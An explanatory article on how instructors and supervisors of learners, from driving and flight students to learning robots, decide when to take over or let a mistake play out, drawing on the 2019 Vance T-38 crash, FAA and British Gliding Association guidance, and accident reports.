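# Intervening early or letting mistakes play out: how overseers of learners trade safety against learning

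## What an overseer weighs when a learner goes wrong

Driving instructors, flight instructors and senior doctors supervise people who can hurt somebody while learning the job. Engineers who train driving programs and robots are in a similar position with machines. When a learner goes wrong, all of these overseers can either step in at once or let the mistake run for a while in the hope that the learner learns from it. An overseer who steps in late may be unable to prevent an accident, but one who always steps in early may produce learners who have never dealt with trouble on their own.

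When a learner driver on a quiet road drifts towards the kerb, the instructor can wait to see whether the learner notices, or give a prompt such as "check your position". The instructor can also take over, by turning the wheel or using the dual controls (a second set of pedals on the passenger side), or end the attempt by having the learner pull in. A prompt differs from a take-over because it leaves the learner in control of the car, however loud or gentle the instructor is. A shouted "brake!" is still a prompt, because the car slows only if the learner hears it, understands it and acts in time, whereas even a light touch on the wheel is a take-over if it moves the car.

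Prompts can teach a good deal. Levin, Cromdal and colleagues (2017), in *Unpacking corrections in mobile instruction*, studied more than 250 hours of video of flying, driving and cycling lessons. They found that when instructors correct a learner, they routinely add what the trouble is and what to do about it, and that how they do this depends closely on what the moving vehicle allows. Silence can teach too, according to *The instructional ability test (part 3)*, the UK Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's guidance for examiners of trainee driving instructors. It counts an instructor's calm silence in a moving car as a form of coaching, since it signals confidence in the pupil.

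### What each choice can cost

Waiting is safe only up to the last recoverable moment, the latest point at which the overseer can still prevent the harm. Suppose a learner driver's front tyre is half a metre from the kerb and closing at a quarter of a metre per second, so it will touch in two seconds. If the instructor needs one second to reach the wheel and turn it, the last recoverable moment is one second away. It comes sooner if the instructor is looking in the mirror, because reacting will take longer.

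Some errors can be prevented only by stepping in long before anything looks wrong. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people supervise programs that were learning to play Atari video games. They call a disaster "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it would prevent it. In Pong, a simple tennis game, entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen is locally avoidable because the player can move the paddle up at the last instant. Losing a point often isn't, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier and the player can no longer reach the ball. The researchers note that driving has disasters of both kinds.

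Stepping in early has drawbacks that are harder to see. If a driving instructor nudges the wheel every time the car drifts, the learner never finds out where the drift would have led. The learner also gets no practice in noticing the drift or in steering back without swerving into the middle of the road. A prompt points out the drift but leaves the learner to correct it, which is one reason to try a prompt before taking over when there is time.

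Flight instructors often argue that intervening too early can impede learning. Machado, an instructor and author, holds that students learn less efficiently when they cannot see the results of their errors, and suspects that some instructors help too much because they do not know how to handle a student's early failures. Plane & Pilot's *When Training Turns Lethal* argues that taking the controls too early may also only postpone the danger, because the student then has to discover the aircraft's bad handling characteristics later and alone. These are the judgements of experienced teachers, and psychologists have tested experimentally whether people learn more from their own mistakes.

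The opposite worry is that a mistake left alone becomes a habit. A learner who drifts close to the kerb ten times and never touches it may conclude that the car belongs there. According to the agency's guidance, pupils who are nearly ready for their driving test may already have bad habits, especially if a relative or friend taught them, and may resist correction. Letting a mistake play out therefore helps only if the learner notices it or somebody points it out soon afterwards.

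Ending the attempt removes the immediate danger if there is a safe place to stop, but the learner loses the rest of the practice. The same guidance gives an example in which an examiner oversees a trainee instructor, who oversees a pupil. If the trainee lets risky situations develop, the examiner may stop the test, have the pupil pull over somewhere safe, and explain the decision to the trainee out of the pupil's hearing.

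Under that test's marking scheme, trainees lose marks both for "leaving the pupil to flounder" and for taking control when the pupil is clearly coping. But the penalties are unequal, because a trainee who puts anyone in immediate danger, so that the examiner has to stop the lesson, fails whatever the total score.

### A rule for when to wait

A short calculation shows how these costs trade against each other. The rule and its numbers are an illustration, invented to show the shape of the decision, and come from no manual or study. Waiting one more moment pays if

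*p × L > q × H*

Here *p* is the chance that the learner notices and corrects the error in that moment, and *L* is the value of the lesson if so. On the other side, *q* is the added chance that the overseer can no longer recover the situation, and *H* is the severity of the harm that follows.

Suppose a student pilot lets the aircraft get too slow, with *p* at 0.3, *L* at £150 and *H*, the cost of a crash, at £5 million. The expected value of the lesson is 0.3 × £150, or £45. Near the ground, waiting one more moment might add a 1 in 10,000 chance that the instructor cannot save the aircraft. That is an expected cost of £500, so the instructor should take over. At altitude, the added chance might be 1 in 10 million, an expected cost of £0.50, so the instructor should wait. *CFI to CFI*, a column for flight instructors from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), likewise advises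 practising the less forgiving manoeuvres higher up, where there is more time to recover.

The break-even point in this example is a *q* of about 1 in 111,000. A moderate error in valuing the lesson does not change either answer. Near the ground, the lesson would have to be worth more than about £1,670 to justify waiting, while at altitude £2 would be enough. Height changes *q* by a factor of a thousand, and few lessons differ in value by nearly that much.

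The kerb case is different because *H* is small. If the worst outcome is a damaged tyre at £100, even a 1 in 5 chance of being too late costs only £20 on average, so the instructor can let the learner hit the kerb. If there is a cyclist between the car and the kerb, *H* runs into millions of pounds and the instructor has to step in early.

An overseer has to keep asking the question because *p* and *q* change over time. As the last recoverable moment approaches, *q* rises. *p* tends to fall, since a learner who has missed the error for three seconds probably won't spot it in the fourth. So the rule usually favors acting some time before the last recoverable moment.

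The rule assumes that a take-over teaches nothing, which is too harsh. Safe Driving for Life's *Managing safety* advises driving instructors to agree beforehand when and how they might intervene, so that the learner does not panic, and to turn any intervention into a lesson as soon as possible afterwards. *L* should therefore count only what the learner gains beyond what that conversation would teach. The rule also leaves out habit. If each unnoticed repetition of an error sets the learner back by £20, and the learner misses it seven times in ten, waiting is worth £14 less. Finally, the rule compares waiting only with taking over, but a prompt may be better than either. A prompt that raised *p* to 0.8 while cutting the value of the lesson to £60 would be worth £48, slightly more than silence, and would probably reduce the risk as well.

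Some people will object to putting a number on the harm of a crash. Saunders and colleagues separate sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, which the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. This distinction is sensible for outcomes but much harder to apply to small chances of an outcome, because any lesson on a public road carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and an overseer who accepted no such chance could never let a beginner drive. In practice, overseers of dangerous work set *H* very high and look for places where *q* is tiny, such as an empty car park for a driver or several thousand feet up for a pilot.

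### Judging the risk in time

The rule's biggest assumption is that the overseer knows *q* in time to act on it. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a human who is left to choose the timing must monitor the robot continuously and accurately predict what it will do next. This is hard to do, and there is some evidence on how people manage it.

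Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Every participant saw the same recording and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who acted closer to when the robot was actually stuck. The researchers attribute this to people who knew the robot giving it more time to recover on its own. Only five participants counted as experienced, and no one could get hurt, so the result is weak evidence of how the same people would time their interventions with a life at stake. But it suggests that two overseers watching the same error can put quite different values on *p* and *q*.

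People may intervene in response to a lack of progress rather than an estimate of the next moment's risk. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three handling tasks. The quality of the robot's action at a given instant was almost the same whether or not people intervened. They took over after the robot had stopped making progress or had slipped back for a period of time. That cue is reasonable for a robot fumbling with an object, but it would be a poor one for an aircraft on final approach, which can seem to be making progress until it is too late to recover.

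Experience does not easily correct a wrong estimate, because the risks that matter are rare. An instructor who takes the 1 in 10,000 gamble near the ground once every working day, about 220 times a year, would on average go some 45 years before a disaster. The instructor could retire with a perfect record, firmly believing that waiting had been safe. Students might not notice anything odd, although colleagues might, as in the case of an instructor in a 2019 crash at Vance Air Force Base in Oklahoma who let errors run further than colleagues did.

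Some systems act too fast for an overseer to judge whether to step in. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a fuel injector pump, which works too fast for a human to supervise as it runs, so engineers have to set its limits in advance. The overseer of a fast machine may have to decide during design when to wait and when to take over, or leave that decision to another program.

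### Who gets the lesson

So far *L* has meant what the learner gains, but sometimes the overseer gains more. An examiner on an ordinary driving test does not teach. Under the agency's guidance in *Car driving test*, examiners should intervene only when public safety requires it, by giving a warning or advice or by using the controls. The guidance lists hitting the kerb as a steering fault for the examiner to record. Examiners let candidates make mistakes because preventing them would keep the examiner from learning whether the candidate can drive. An instructor who waits gets some of the same benefit, because an error that the pupil corrects alone is evidence that the pupil needs less help next time.

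An organisation can also learn from a mistake, sometimes one from which the learner learned very little. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents a failure beforehand or as it develops, from oversight, much of which happens after the event and includes reporting near misses. Even when an instructor cuts an error short within a second, a flying school can change its syllabus in response, provided someone records what happened.

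Lessons can also be reused more widely when the learner is a machine. Saunders and colleagues used a human overseer's decisions about one game-playing program to train an automatic safeguard, which could then protect a different program that the human had never watched. A driving instructor cannot transfer good reflexes to another instructor in this way. But the harm from a mistake may fall on a pedestrian or a patient who gains nothing from the lesson, so an overseer who considers only losses to the learner and the organisation will wait too long to intervene.

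### When the learner is a machine

What a machine can learn from a mistake depends on how engineers train it. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A crude policy for Pong is to move the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as a full game of Pong.

In *supervised learning*, engineers give a program many examples with the right answers and adjust it until its answers match. Saunders and colleagues trained their safeguard this way, using game situations and proposed actions, each labelled with whether the human had blocked the action. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the actions that an expert took or would take. A driving program might receive thousands of camera pictures, each with the steering angle a human driver chose at that instant, and learn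 to steer likewise. Such a program can learn without anything going wrong. But if the human driver never drifted towards the kerb, the recordings contain no example of how to steer away from it.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward. A Pong program might receive +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each it loses, and over many episodes it comes to favour actions that earn more reward. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program of the common "model-free" kind, which does not work out the consequences of its actions in advance, will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one and received the bad result. An overseer who blocks every disastrous action therefore also prevents the program from learning to avoid such actions, unless the overseer supplies a substitute for the bad result, such as a penalty for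 the attempt.

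## The 2019 crash at Vance Air Force Base

On 21 November 2019, a flight instructor and a student died in a crash while landing a T-38C Talon at Vance Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The US Air Force uses the T-38C, a supersonic two-seat jet, to train future fighter and bomber pilots. The instructor, Lt. Col. John "Matt" Kincade, was 47 and had a reputation for letting students' mistakes play out. The student, 2nd Lt. Travis Wilkie, was 23. Brig. Gen. Evan Pettus led the Accident Investigation Board, whose 1 May 2020 report addressed whether Kincade should have taken over sooner.

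### The landing

The two men were making a formation landing, in which two aircraft touch down side by side on one runway, almost together. They had not planned to. Kincade suggested it in flight, about half an hour before the crash, and Wilkie agreed, according to the cockpit transcript quoted in Pawlyk's *After Fatal Jet Crash, the Pilots Got Blamed* (2020). The wind was gusting to 22 knots but blew almost straight down the runway, which a former T-38 instructor described as normal for Vance.

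Late in the approach Kincade prompted Wilkie by saying, "let's get lined up on the runway". Wilkie kept the controls. Kincade's next words in the transcript came 29 seconds later, after the landing had gone wrong.

Air Force Times' *Family blasts fatal T-38 crash report as grossly incomplete* (2020) gives the board's account of what happened in between. The two jets approached in a stable formation, but Wilkie, on the left, was about 10 feet farther out than he should have been. The wide spacing kept him clear of the other jet but put him nearer the left edge of the runway. He then raised the nose to match the other aircraft. The instructor sits behind the student in a T-38, so the raised nose blocked Kincade's view of the runway as the jet kept drifting left.

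Wilkie touched down with the left wheel about 15 feet from the runway's edge, still pointing 1 to 2 degrees to the left. He immediately began an aerobrake, holding the nose high so that air resistance would slow the aircraft, to try to drop back behind the other jet. But the T-38 was still moving almost fast enough to fly, and raising the nose added lift, so it rose slightly off the runway.

Less than a second later, Wilkie applied right rudder to get away from the edge. The rudder, a hinged surface on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right, a movement called yaw. When a T-38 is off the ground with its nose high, rudder also makes it roll, so that one wing drops. The aircraft rolled and yawed to the right, came down with its right wing low and skidded towards the other jet.

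Kincade called "Go around!", the instruction to abandon a landing, add power and climb away. Pettus believed that Kincade took control at about this point, levelled the wings, stopped the skid and pulled back hard on the stick to fly over the other aircraft. The T-38 was too slow to clear it. Its landing gear caught the other jet's wingtip, and it rolled over the top and hit the ground upside down, killing Kincade and Wilkie. The two pilots in the other jet were unhurt, and the board thought that the two men had probably saved them by trying to avoid the collision.

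### What the board found and what it inferred

Air Force accident reports separate a summary of facts from the board president's opinion about causes. Federal law bars using that opinion as evidence in a court case arising from the accident, according to a notice in the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a later T-38 crash, at Laughlin Air Force Base in Texas. The most relevant conclusion about the Vance crash, that Kincade misjudged the risk and so took over too late, is such an opinion.

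The findings of fact include the spacing, the drift, the distance from the edge, Wilkie's control inputs and what witnesses told the board about Kincade. Fellow instructors consistently called him "one of the most capable and dedicated" T-38C instructors at Vance. Some also said that his confidence in his own abilities led him to let student errors progress further than other instructors would have, so that students would learn more from them. The board found no evidence that he ever disregarded safety when flying.

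The investigation could not determine whether Kincade noticed the drift. Pettus thought he most likely did, and chose not to correct it because Wilkie still had room to land safely. The remark about lining up supports this view, since it shows that Kincade was watching the alignment half a minute earlier, but the blocked view counts against it. The evidence therefore cannot show whether Kincade needed to watch more closely or, having seen the drift, to weigh the risk of waiting differently.

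The testimony about his habits also has limits. Colleagues gave it after a fatal accident, when an instructor's tolerance of errors looks more significant than it did before. The base was flying about 225 training missions a day at the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Family Calls USAF Report on Fatal T-38 Crash 'Grossly and Unjustly Incomplete'*. A crash investigation does not count the errors that instructors let run without harm. Kincade's students may have become better pilots than other instructors' students, but the published accounts don't compare them.

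### A margin for the next mistake

If the drift had been the only error, the crew would still have had time to correct it after touchdown. A T-38C in the Laughlin accident touched down at 138 knots, or about 233 feet per second. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 1 to 2 degrees off course moves sideways at 4 to 8 feet per second, so a wheel 15 feet from the edge would reach it in roughly two to four seconds. This rough estimate is not the board's, but it is consistent with Pettus's view that Wilkie had enough room.

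The right rudder removed that margin. Pettus believed that Kincade did not know about the rudder until the rapid roll had begun, and that by then nobody could have prevented the collision. If Kincade took even one second to recognise and counter the roll, the T-38 would have travelled about 230 feet in that time, with another jet alongside. Kincade also had no time to react to the premature aerobrake, because the rudder followed in less than a second. The last chance to prevent the crash therefore came before the fatal error was visible, and probably before Wilkie had made it. To be sure of preventing the crash, Kincade would have had to take over while the visible problem was still a drift that Wilkie could have survived.

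The same difficulty arises whenever an overseer judges a learner by how a machine moves, because the movement shows what the learner did a moment ago. Watching the learner's hands and feet would give earlier warning, but an instructor in the back seat of a T-38 can't see the student's feet.

In Kincade's defence, the error was hard to predict. This was Wilkie's 56th sortie (training flight) in the T-38, and the board called the rudder input an uncommon mistake for a student with that much experience, so an instructor would have been about right to put its chance close to zero. But an instructor does not have to predict which mistake comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student near touchdown could make any of twenty serious errors, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one is about 2 per cent, which is high when the result may be a collision.

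Wilkie's errors were also connected. He applied right rudder because he had drifted close to the left edge. An uncorrected mistake often leaves the learner with a harder task and less time, which makes a second mistake more likely. So the overseer's margin has to cover the learner's next mistake as well as the present one, and the added risk *q* in the rule for when to wait has to include both.

Taken too far, this would stop an instructor from ever letting a student land, since some sequence of errors can always cause a crash. The margin an instructor needs depends on what is nearby. On an empty runway, the same bounce and roll might have wrecked the aircraft or run it onto the grass, but the aircraft could not have hit a second jet.

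### The family's objections and the end of formation landings

Wilkie's parents, Carlene and Don Wilkie, called the report "grossly and unjustly incomplete" on the day of its release. They argued the board should have named the formation landing as an "obvious contributing cause". They also blamed the age of the aircraft, a type in service since 1961, and what they described as its tendency to flip when landing at low speed. The Air Force's training command told Pawlyk that the aircraft's condition was not a factor.

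The family's most important objection was that keeping both people alive in those conditions should not have been Kincade's responsibility, because students in this manoeuvre can make small errors within "hundredths of a second", too fast for any instructor to correct. Pettus's account partly supports them, since he also thought the collision was unavoidable once the roll began. He concluded that Kincade should have taken over earlier, whereas the family concluded that nobody should have been attempting the landing. Both conclusions can be right. If an overseer cannot react in time, someone has to decide before the flight whether the risk is acceptable.

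There is also good evidence that the lesson was worth little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Stops T-38 Formation Landings After 2019 Fatal Crash* reports that Kincade and two senior colleagues had discussed the need for formation landings the night before he died. Front-line squadrons had almost stopped using them. Two years before the crash, the Air Force had cut the course requirement from five landings, at least three of them of "fair" quality, to two that could be "unsatisfactory", and Wilkie had already done two. The squadron's commander told investigators that instructors, too, were now making fewer of these landings and were "a lot less proficient" at them.

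The former T-38 instructor defended the manoeuvre, telling Pawlyk that it lets a pilot follow another aircraft to the ground in bad weather or an emergency. A former F-15 pilot had needed it once in 22 years, in a snowstorm, but still thought the need was too rare to justify the risk of regular practice. That pilot's former training unit had already dropped formation landings after a rudder cable failed on an F-15 that was landing alone and the jet left the runway. The unit's leaders reasoned that the same failure beside another aircraft would have been catastrophic.

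On 5 March 2020 the Air Force suspended formation landings in undergraduate pilot training. Students still practise formation approaches, but at a set altitude the aircraft separate and land one after the other. The training command told Pawlyk that it might bring the landings back if needed.

### Montgomery and Laughlin, 2021

Two more fatal T-38 training accidents followed in 2021, and in both, investigators examined why the instructor had not acted sooner. Neither investigation concluded that the instructor had let a mistake continue so the student would learn from it.

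The first happened on 19 February at Montgomery, Alabama, during a circling approach, in which the pilot flies towards the airport on instruments and then turns by eye to line up with the runway. According to a summary by Air Education and Training Command (2021), which runs Air Force pilot training, the instructor told the student to change course and slow down. The student pulled the throttles back to idle, the engines' minimum power, and left them there for 18 seconds before the instructor took control and selected full power. The aircraft kept sinking, hit power lines and crashed short of the runway, killing both pilots.

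As at Vance, the danger built up before it was obvious. Pulling back the throttles was a reasonable response to the instructor's prompt and became dangerous only in the seconds that followed, as the aircraft lost speed. According to Air Force Times' *Pilots errors upon descent led to fatal T-38 crash in February* (2021), the board noted that a T-38 on this kind of approach can sink too fast without any stall warning, the signal that the wings are about to lose lift. The board's president found that the instructor had lost track of the situation and failed to act in time. But the next mistake was easier to predict here than at Vance, because training records showed that the student had repeatedly become overwhelmed near the airport, and the instructor was inexperienced.

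The Laughlin accident, on 19 November, involved a procedure that remained in use after the ban on formation landings. In this procedure, two jets approach together, then one lands while the other makes a low approach, adding power and staying in the air. The crews never confirmed which aircraft would land, and both tried to. After the formation split, one jet descended below the other, and neither crew could see the other aircraft.

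According to the U.S. Air Force's report, the student in the upper jet noticed that something was wrong and told his instructor, "I don't have sight of him." A few seconds later he asked whether the instructor could see the other aircraft. The instructor, who had been coaching him on speed and glide path (the angle of descent), replied, "Yeah, he's…he's gone." The other jet was about 60 feet beneath them. The board president calculated that the instructor had about 10 seconds left to order a go-around, ask the other pilot's position or take control. Instead the student, apparently reassured, continued the landing and came down on the other aircraft. The student was killed, and the instructor was too badly injured for the board to interview. The board therefore had to infer from recordings, flight data and simulator tests that the instructor was not watching the other jet.

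The coaching at Laughlin seems to have distracted from the more serious danger. An overseer correcting a small error may miss a larger one, even when the learner points it out. The investigators also found that no written guidance defined the procedure and that instructors disagreed about how to fly it. The Air Force then changed its rules for formation approaches again, according to Military Times' *Air Force changes formation approach rules again after fatal training jet crash* (2022).

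## When flight instructors are told to take the controls

Air Force investigators thought the instructor at Vance had waited too long, but aviation authorities also warn instructors against taking over too soon. Since at least 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised flight instructors not to take the controls the moment a student makes a mistake. British gliding instructors once learned to give students as much handling time as possible. Their governing body, the British Gliding Association (BGA), has since replaced that advice with a list of errors that require an immediate take-over.

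### Part of the way into a mistake

The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* (2008) says that, "safety permitting", it is often better to let students go part of the way into a mistake and find a way out. The current edition, from 2020, keeps the passage almost unchanged, apart from calling students "learners".

The FAA's example is a weight-shift aircraft, a light machine steered with a control bar. Moving the bar right turns the aircraft left, but beginners tend to move it the way they want to go. If the instructor allows this, the aircraft turns the wrong way and the student gets a clear lesson. The FAA adds that students who seldom get to correct an error struggle to learn a manoeuvre properly.

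A wrong turn at a safe height is an easy example because it harms nobody and the student can see the error without help. But a student who flies an approach slightly too slowly may not notice until the aircraft drops onto the runway.

Elsewhere the FAA seems to contradict itself. Chapter 3 of the current *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* says that learners "should not be allowed to practice mistakes", because it is harder to unlearn a mistake and then learn the skill than to learn the skill correctly the first time.

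The two pieces of advice are compatible if practising a mistake means repeating it without noticing it. The warning in chapter 3 comes in a passage about giving learners feedback as soon as possible, and in chapter 8 the FAA explains that learners will probably keep repeating errors that nobody points out. A student who flies ten slow approaches without comment is practising flying slowly, but turning the wrong way, seeing the error and turning back is practice in correcting it. On this reading, an instructor may let an error run once but must make sure the student knows about it before the next attempt.

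The FAA also treats misunderstandings differently from clumsy handling. It suggests that before students fly a new manoeuvre, they talk the instructor through it while the instructor flies. If a student has the steps in the wrong order, the instructor can correct this before the student also has to control the aircraft. Students then get room to make handling errors, which they can often feel and see for themselves.

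The FAA doesn't specify how far "part of the way" should be. The only firm limit it sets is the instructor's own ability to notice a problem, decide what to do and react in time. That limit is close to the last recoverable moment, but each instructor has to judge where it lies, and a confident one may set it too late. The FAA cites no experiment for either piece of advice.

### The British list of triggers

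The British Gliding Association's *Take-Over Guidelines* (2016) leave much less to judgement. Even very experienced instructors must take over immediately when the student makes a potentially dangerous error.

Several of the BGA's examples concern winch launches, in which a cable pulls the glider into a steep climb. If the cable breaks, or the instructor simulates a break, the glider is left pointing upwards with nothing pulling it and quickly loses speed. The student has to lower the nose and regain speed before turning or opening the airbrakes, panels on the wings that make the glider descend more steeply. The BGA's triggers for a take-over are:

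- after a simulated launch failure, the student does not lower the nose far enough, lets the speed fall below the minimum for an approach, turns the wrong way, or opens the airbrakes too soon
- a wing drops during the launch and the student does not release the cable
- the student makes the final turn before landing too low
- the approach becomes shallower
- the student does not round out (level off just above the ground) at the right height
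- the student uses the recovery for a spin when the glider is in a spiral dive, where the speed is already building up and pushing the stick forward makes it worse

After taking over, the instructor should demonstrate the safe way to fly the manoeuvre. Near the ground, the instructor should not hand control back.

With a trigger of this kind, the instructor doesn't have to estimate *p*, the chance that the student will recover, or *q*, the chance that the situation will get out of hand. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a slow aircraft, that the lesson from waiting is worth £45 on average and a crash would cost £5 million. If waiting adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of a crash, it costs £250 on average, so the instructor should take over. But an instructor who underestimates the risk tenfold will think waiting costs only £25, and will wait. That mistake loses £205 on average (£250 minus the £45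 lesson), whereas taking over unnecessarily loses at most £45. A crude rule can therefore do better than a skilled instructor's estimate when the estimate is likely to be wrong and the potential harm is large.

Gliding instructors can misjudge risk. Jarvis and Harris (2011), in *Instructor Perceptions of the Accident Likelihood Faced by Recently Trained Glider Pilots*, asked 58 instructors at what level of experience pilots have the highest accident rate. Their estimates averaged about 296 hours, but the rate is highest among pilots with less than 10 hours of solo flying. A few very high guesses could have pulled up the average, and knowing accident statistics is a different skill from judging a student's approach. Still, the result gives little reason to trust instructors' intuitions about who is in danger.

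Fixed triggers still leave some judgement to the instructor, who has to decide whether a turn is "low" or the nose is down far enough. The BGA offers its list only as examples. Instructors who follow the triggers will also sometimes take over when the student was about to correct the error.

### Value for money and the meaning of silence

The BGA accepts that in some of these situations the instructor may be far from their own limit. It still says the instructor should take over at once, because letting a student fly unsafely implies that the flying is acceptable.

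This is plausible, since a student who hears nothing has little else to judge by. It also fits the UK driving examiners' view that an instructor's calm silence shows confidence in the pupil. That silence encourages a pupil who is driving well, but it will mislead one who is making mistakes. Some algorithms for training machines also treat an overseer's silence as approval. But this isn't enough to justify taking over, because an instructor can break the silence with a prompt or explain the error straight after landing. The case for taking the controls also has to rest on the danger, because a prompt works only if the student acts on it in time.

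Students normally pay by the minute in the air, so instructors may also delay a take-over to avoid using up the student's flying time. According to the BGA, in many late take-over accidents the instructor had let the student carry on past the trigger to give better "value for money". The BGA calls this "never the right course of action" and says that taking over and demonstrating is good value. It also acknowledges that many instructors have had to change their habits, because they were taught decades ago to give the student maximum handling time.

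### Three chances to take over

The BGA illustrated late take-over with three examples from accident reports, marking where the instructors should have acted. The first began with a winch-launch failure at 400 feet.

| What the student did | The BGA's annotation |
|---|---|
| Lowered the nose to the correct attitude | Take over if the glider is not gaining speed |
| Turned right at 42 knots | Take over |
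| Flew downwind, with the speed down to 40 knots | Take over |
| Began another right turn, far too slowly | Too late to avoid the accident |

The instructor did not announce a take-over until the last turn. During the take-over, the student applied too much right rudder, the speed fell to 35 knots and the glider spun, causing serious injury.

The glider was too slow at the first turn and even slower on the downwind leg, so the instructor had nearly the same warning at each chance to intervene. The student did nothing about the speed. The longer the student failed to notice, the less reason the instructor had to expect a correction, and the glider was losing the height it needed to recover.

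In another of the accidents, the instructor had only one chance to intervene. A wing dropped as soon as the helper holding the wingtip let go. The instructor saw it but waited for the student, an experienced pilot, to correct it. The glider swung round violently on the ground and suffered substantial damage.

These cases illustrate the rule but do not test it well. When the BGA marked the missed chances, it already knew how each flight had ended, and it chose accidents that made its point. It does not report how many times an instructor waited just as long and the student recovered.

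### When a prompt takes control

The British Gliding Association's current guidance keeps the same position. The teaching section of its *Instructor Manual* (October 2025) says that instructors who take over to avoid trouble should do so "earlier rather than later", especially near the ground, and then demonstrate correct handling. It says that late take-over causes many instructing accidents, but gives no figures. It also rejects "calibrated frights", which suggests that some instructors have used fear to teach.

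According to the BGA manual, a prompt can be "tantamount to taking control" when the student's task is to make a judgement. For example, a student flying the circuit, the pattern around the airfield before landing, has to judge whether the glider is in the right place. If the instructor asks what the student thinks of the position, the student may infer that it is wrong. With some students, even a cough can act as a prompt.

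When an instructor hints at what to do next, the student still has the stick, but the instructor has made the decision that the student was supposed to practise. The instructor may then think the student can plan a circuit when the student has learned to read the instructor's hints instead.

The BGA suggests telling students that the instructor will often ask about their position, even when it is perfect, so that they can't infer from the question that something is wrong. After a direct order such as "Turn left now", the instructor should tell the student to plan the rest of the circuit. Instructors who take the controls only to explain something should say so, since students may otherwise assume they made a mistake.

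### What three Australian accidents add

On 16 January 1996, a student was landing a small training aircraft at Jandakot, near Perth in Western Australia. On the final approach, the airspeed fell below the target. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 1996) found that the instructor was monitoring the low airspeed but let it continue past the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Neither corrected it, and the aircraft landed heavily and was substantially damaged. The instructor had reportedly wanted the student to recognise the error without help.

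Jandakot is a clearer example of deliberate waiting than Vance, where investigators had to infer the instructor's reasons. The ATSB thought the Jandakot instructor's inexperience had probably contributed to the misjudgement. A fixed trigger would have suited this case well because airspeed appears on a dial. A school could tell its instructors to abandon any approach if airspeed falls a set number of knots below target. The student could still have had a few seconds to notice the low airspeed.

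Ten months earlier, an instructor at Archerfield in Queensland had unintentionally waited too long. The student had made four very satisfactory landings, but on the fifth approach flared (raised the nose to slow the descent before touchdown) too high above the runway. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground before the instructor could take control. The ATSB (1996) concluded that the good landings had left the instructor unprepared.

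Four good landings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a student who spoils one landing in five will still make four good ones in a row about 41 per cent of the time. The BGA's triggers include failing to round out at the right height, but an instructor has to be ready to act on them, so the FAA's advice to always guard the controls is more relevant here.

The third accident happened on 7 November 2025 near Newcastle Waters, in Australia's Northern Territory, where a pilot was training to fly a Cessna 172 at low level. According to the ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Cessna 172, VH-SCU* (2026), the instructor had about 24,500 flying hours and the pilot about 300. They were flying along a creek, about 300 feet above the ground, when it bent sharply to the right.

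The pilot banked steeply to follow it, and both pilot and instructor noticed the nose begin to drop. The instructor expected the pilot to add power, as the pilot had done successfully in earlier training. Instead the pilot pulled back sharply on the controls to tighten the turn, which almost certainly stalled the aircraft. The pilot then tried to level the wings while still pulling back, which kept the aircraft stalled.

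The instructor tried to push the controls the other way but could not overcome the pilot's grip. The pilot remembered letting go after hearing the instructor announce a take-over, but the instructor could not remember saying anything. By the time the instructor's inputs could take effect, the aircraft was below the treetops. The instructor used full power and right rudder to keep it from hitting the ground nose first, which probably made the crash less severe. The instructor had minor injuries and the pilot was unhurt.

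The ATSB did not fault the instructor for waiting. A slight drop of the nose in a steep turn is a fairly common error, and earlier in the flight the pilot had shown the right technique for steep turns and stalls at about 2,000 feet. But the investigators cited research showing that pilots under sudden stress may fall back on instinct. An overseer who has watched a learner handle a problem in calm conditions may therefore expect too much when the same problem comes as a surprise.

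Height mattered again, because a stalled aircraft has less time to recover when it is low. At an illustrative sink rate of 50 feet per second, it would have 40 seconds from 2,000 feet but only six from 300. Some of that time was lost to a struggle over the controls. The FAA warns instructors that anxious learners can be "incredibly strong" and that many accidents have followed confusion about who was flying. It recommends that the instructor and student agree before the flight on the words they will use to hand over control. The BGA asks instructors to say the words even in an emergency, if there is time, because the student is then more likely to let go.

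So how long an overseer can safely wait depends on the learner as well as on the overseer's own reactions. An instructor who needs one second to react and two more to get the student off the controls has to start three seconds before the aircraft becomes unrecoverable. In the BGA's winch accident, too, the student made things worse while the instructor was taking over.

These accidents support acting early near the ground, but the evidence they offer for fixed triggers is mixed. A speed limit would probably have prevented the heavy landing at Jandakot, whereas at Archerfield the instructor needed to be more alert. In the Cessna, only a very strict trigger, such as taking over at any unplanned descent below 500 feet, would have caught the error before the pilot pulled back. That trigger would also have interrupted many turns that a student could have corrected. Gliding Australia's *Lessons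 in Managing Training* points out that, close to the ground, even a correct intervention may come too late. For some low-level exercises, deciding how high to fly may be more useful than deciding when to take over.

### The case for letting students correct themselves

Many instructors worry more about teaching that is too helpful. In *To Err Is Essential for Learning*, the flight educators' society SAFE argues that students learn inefficiently if lessons leave no room for error. It says they learn best by making small mistakes and correcting them with guidance, and it prefers asking a student why something happened to taking the controls and lecturing. A student whose instructor fixes every deviation may fly accurately in lessons but not know how to recover when flying alone. Machado's complaint about over-helpful instructors is part of the same argument.

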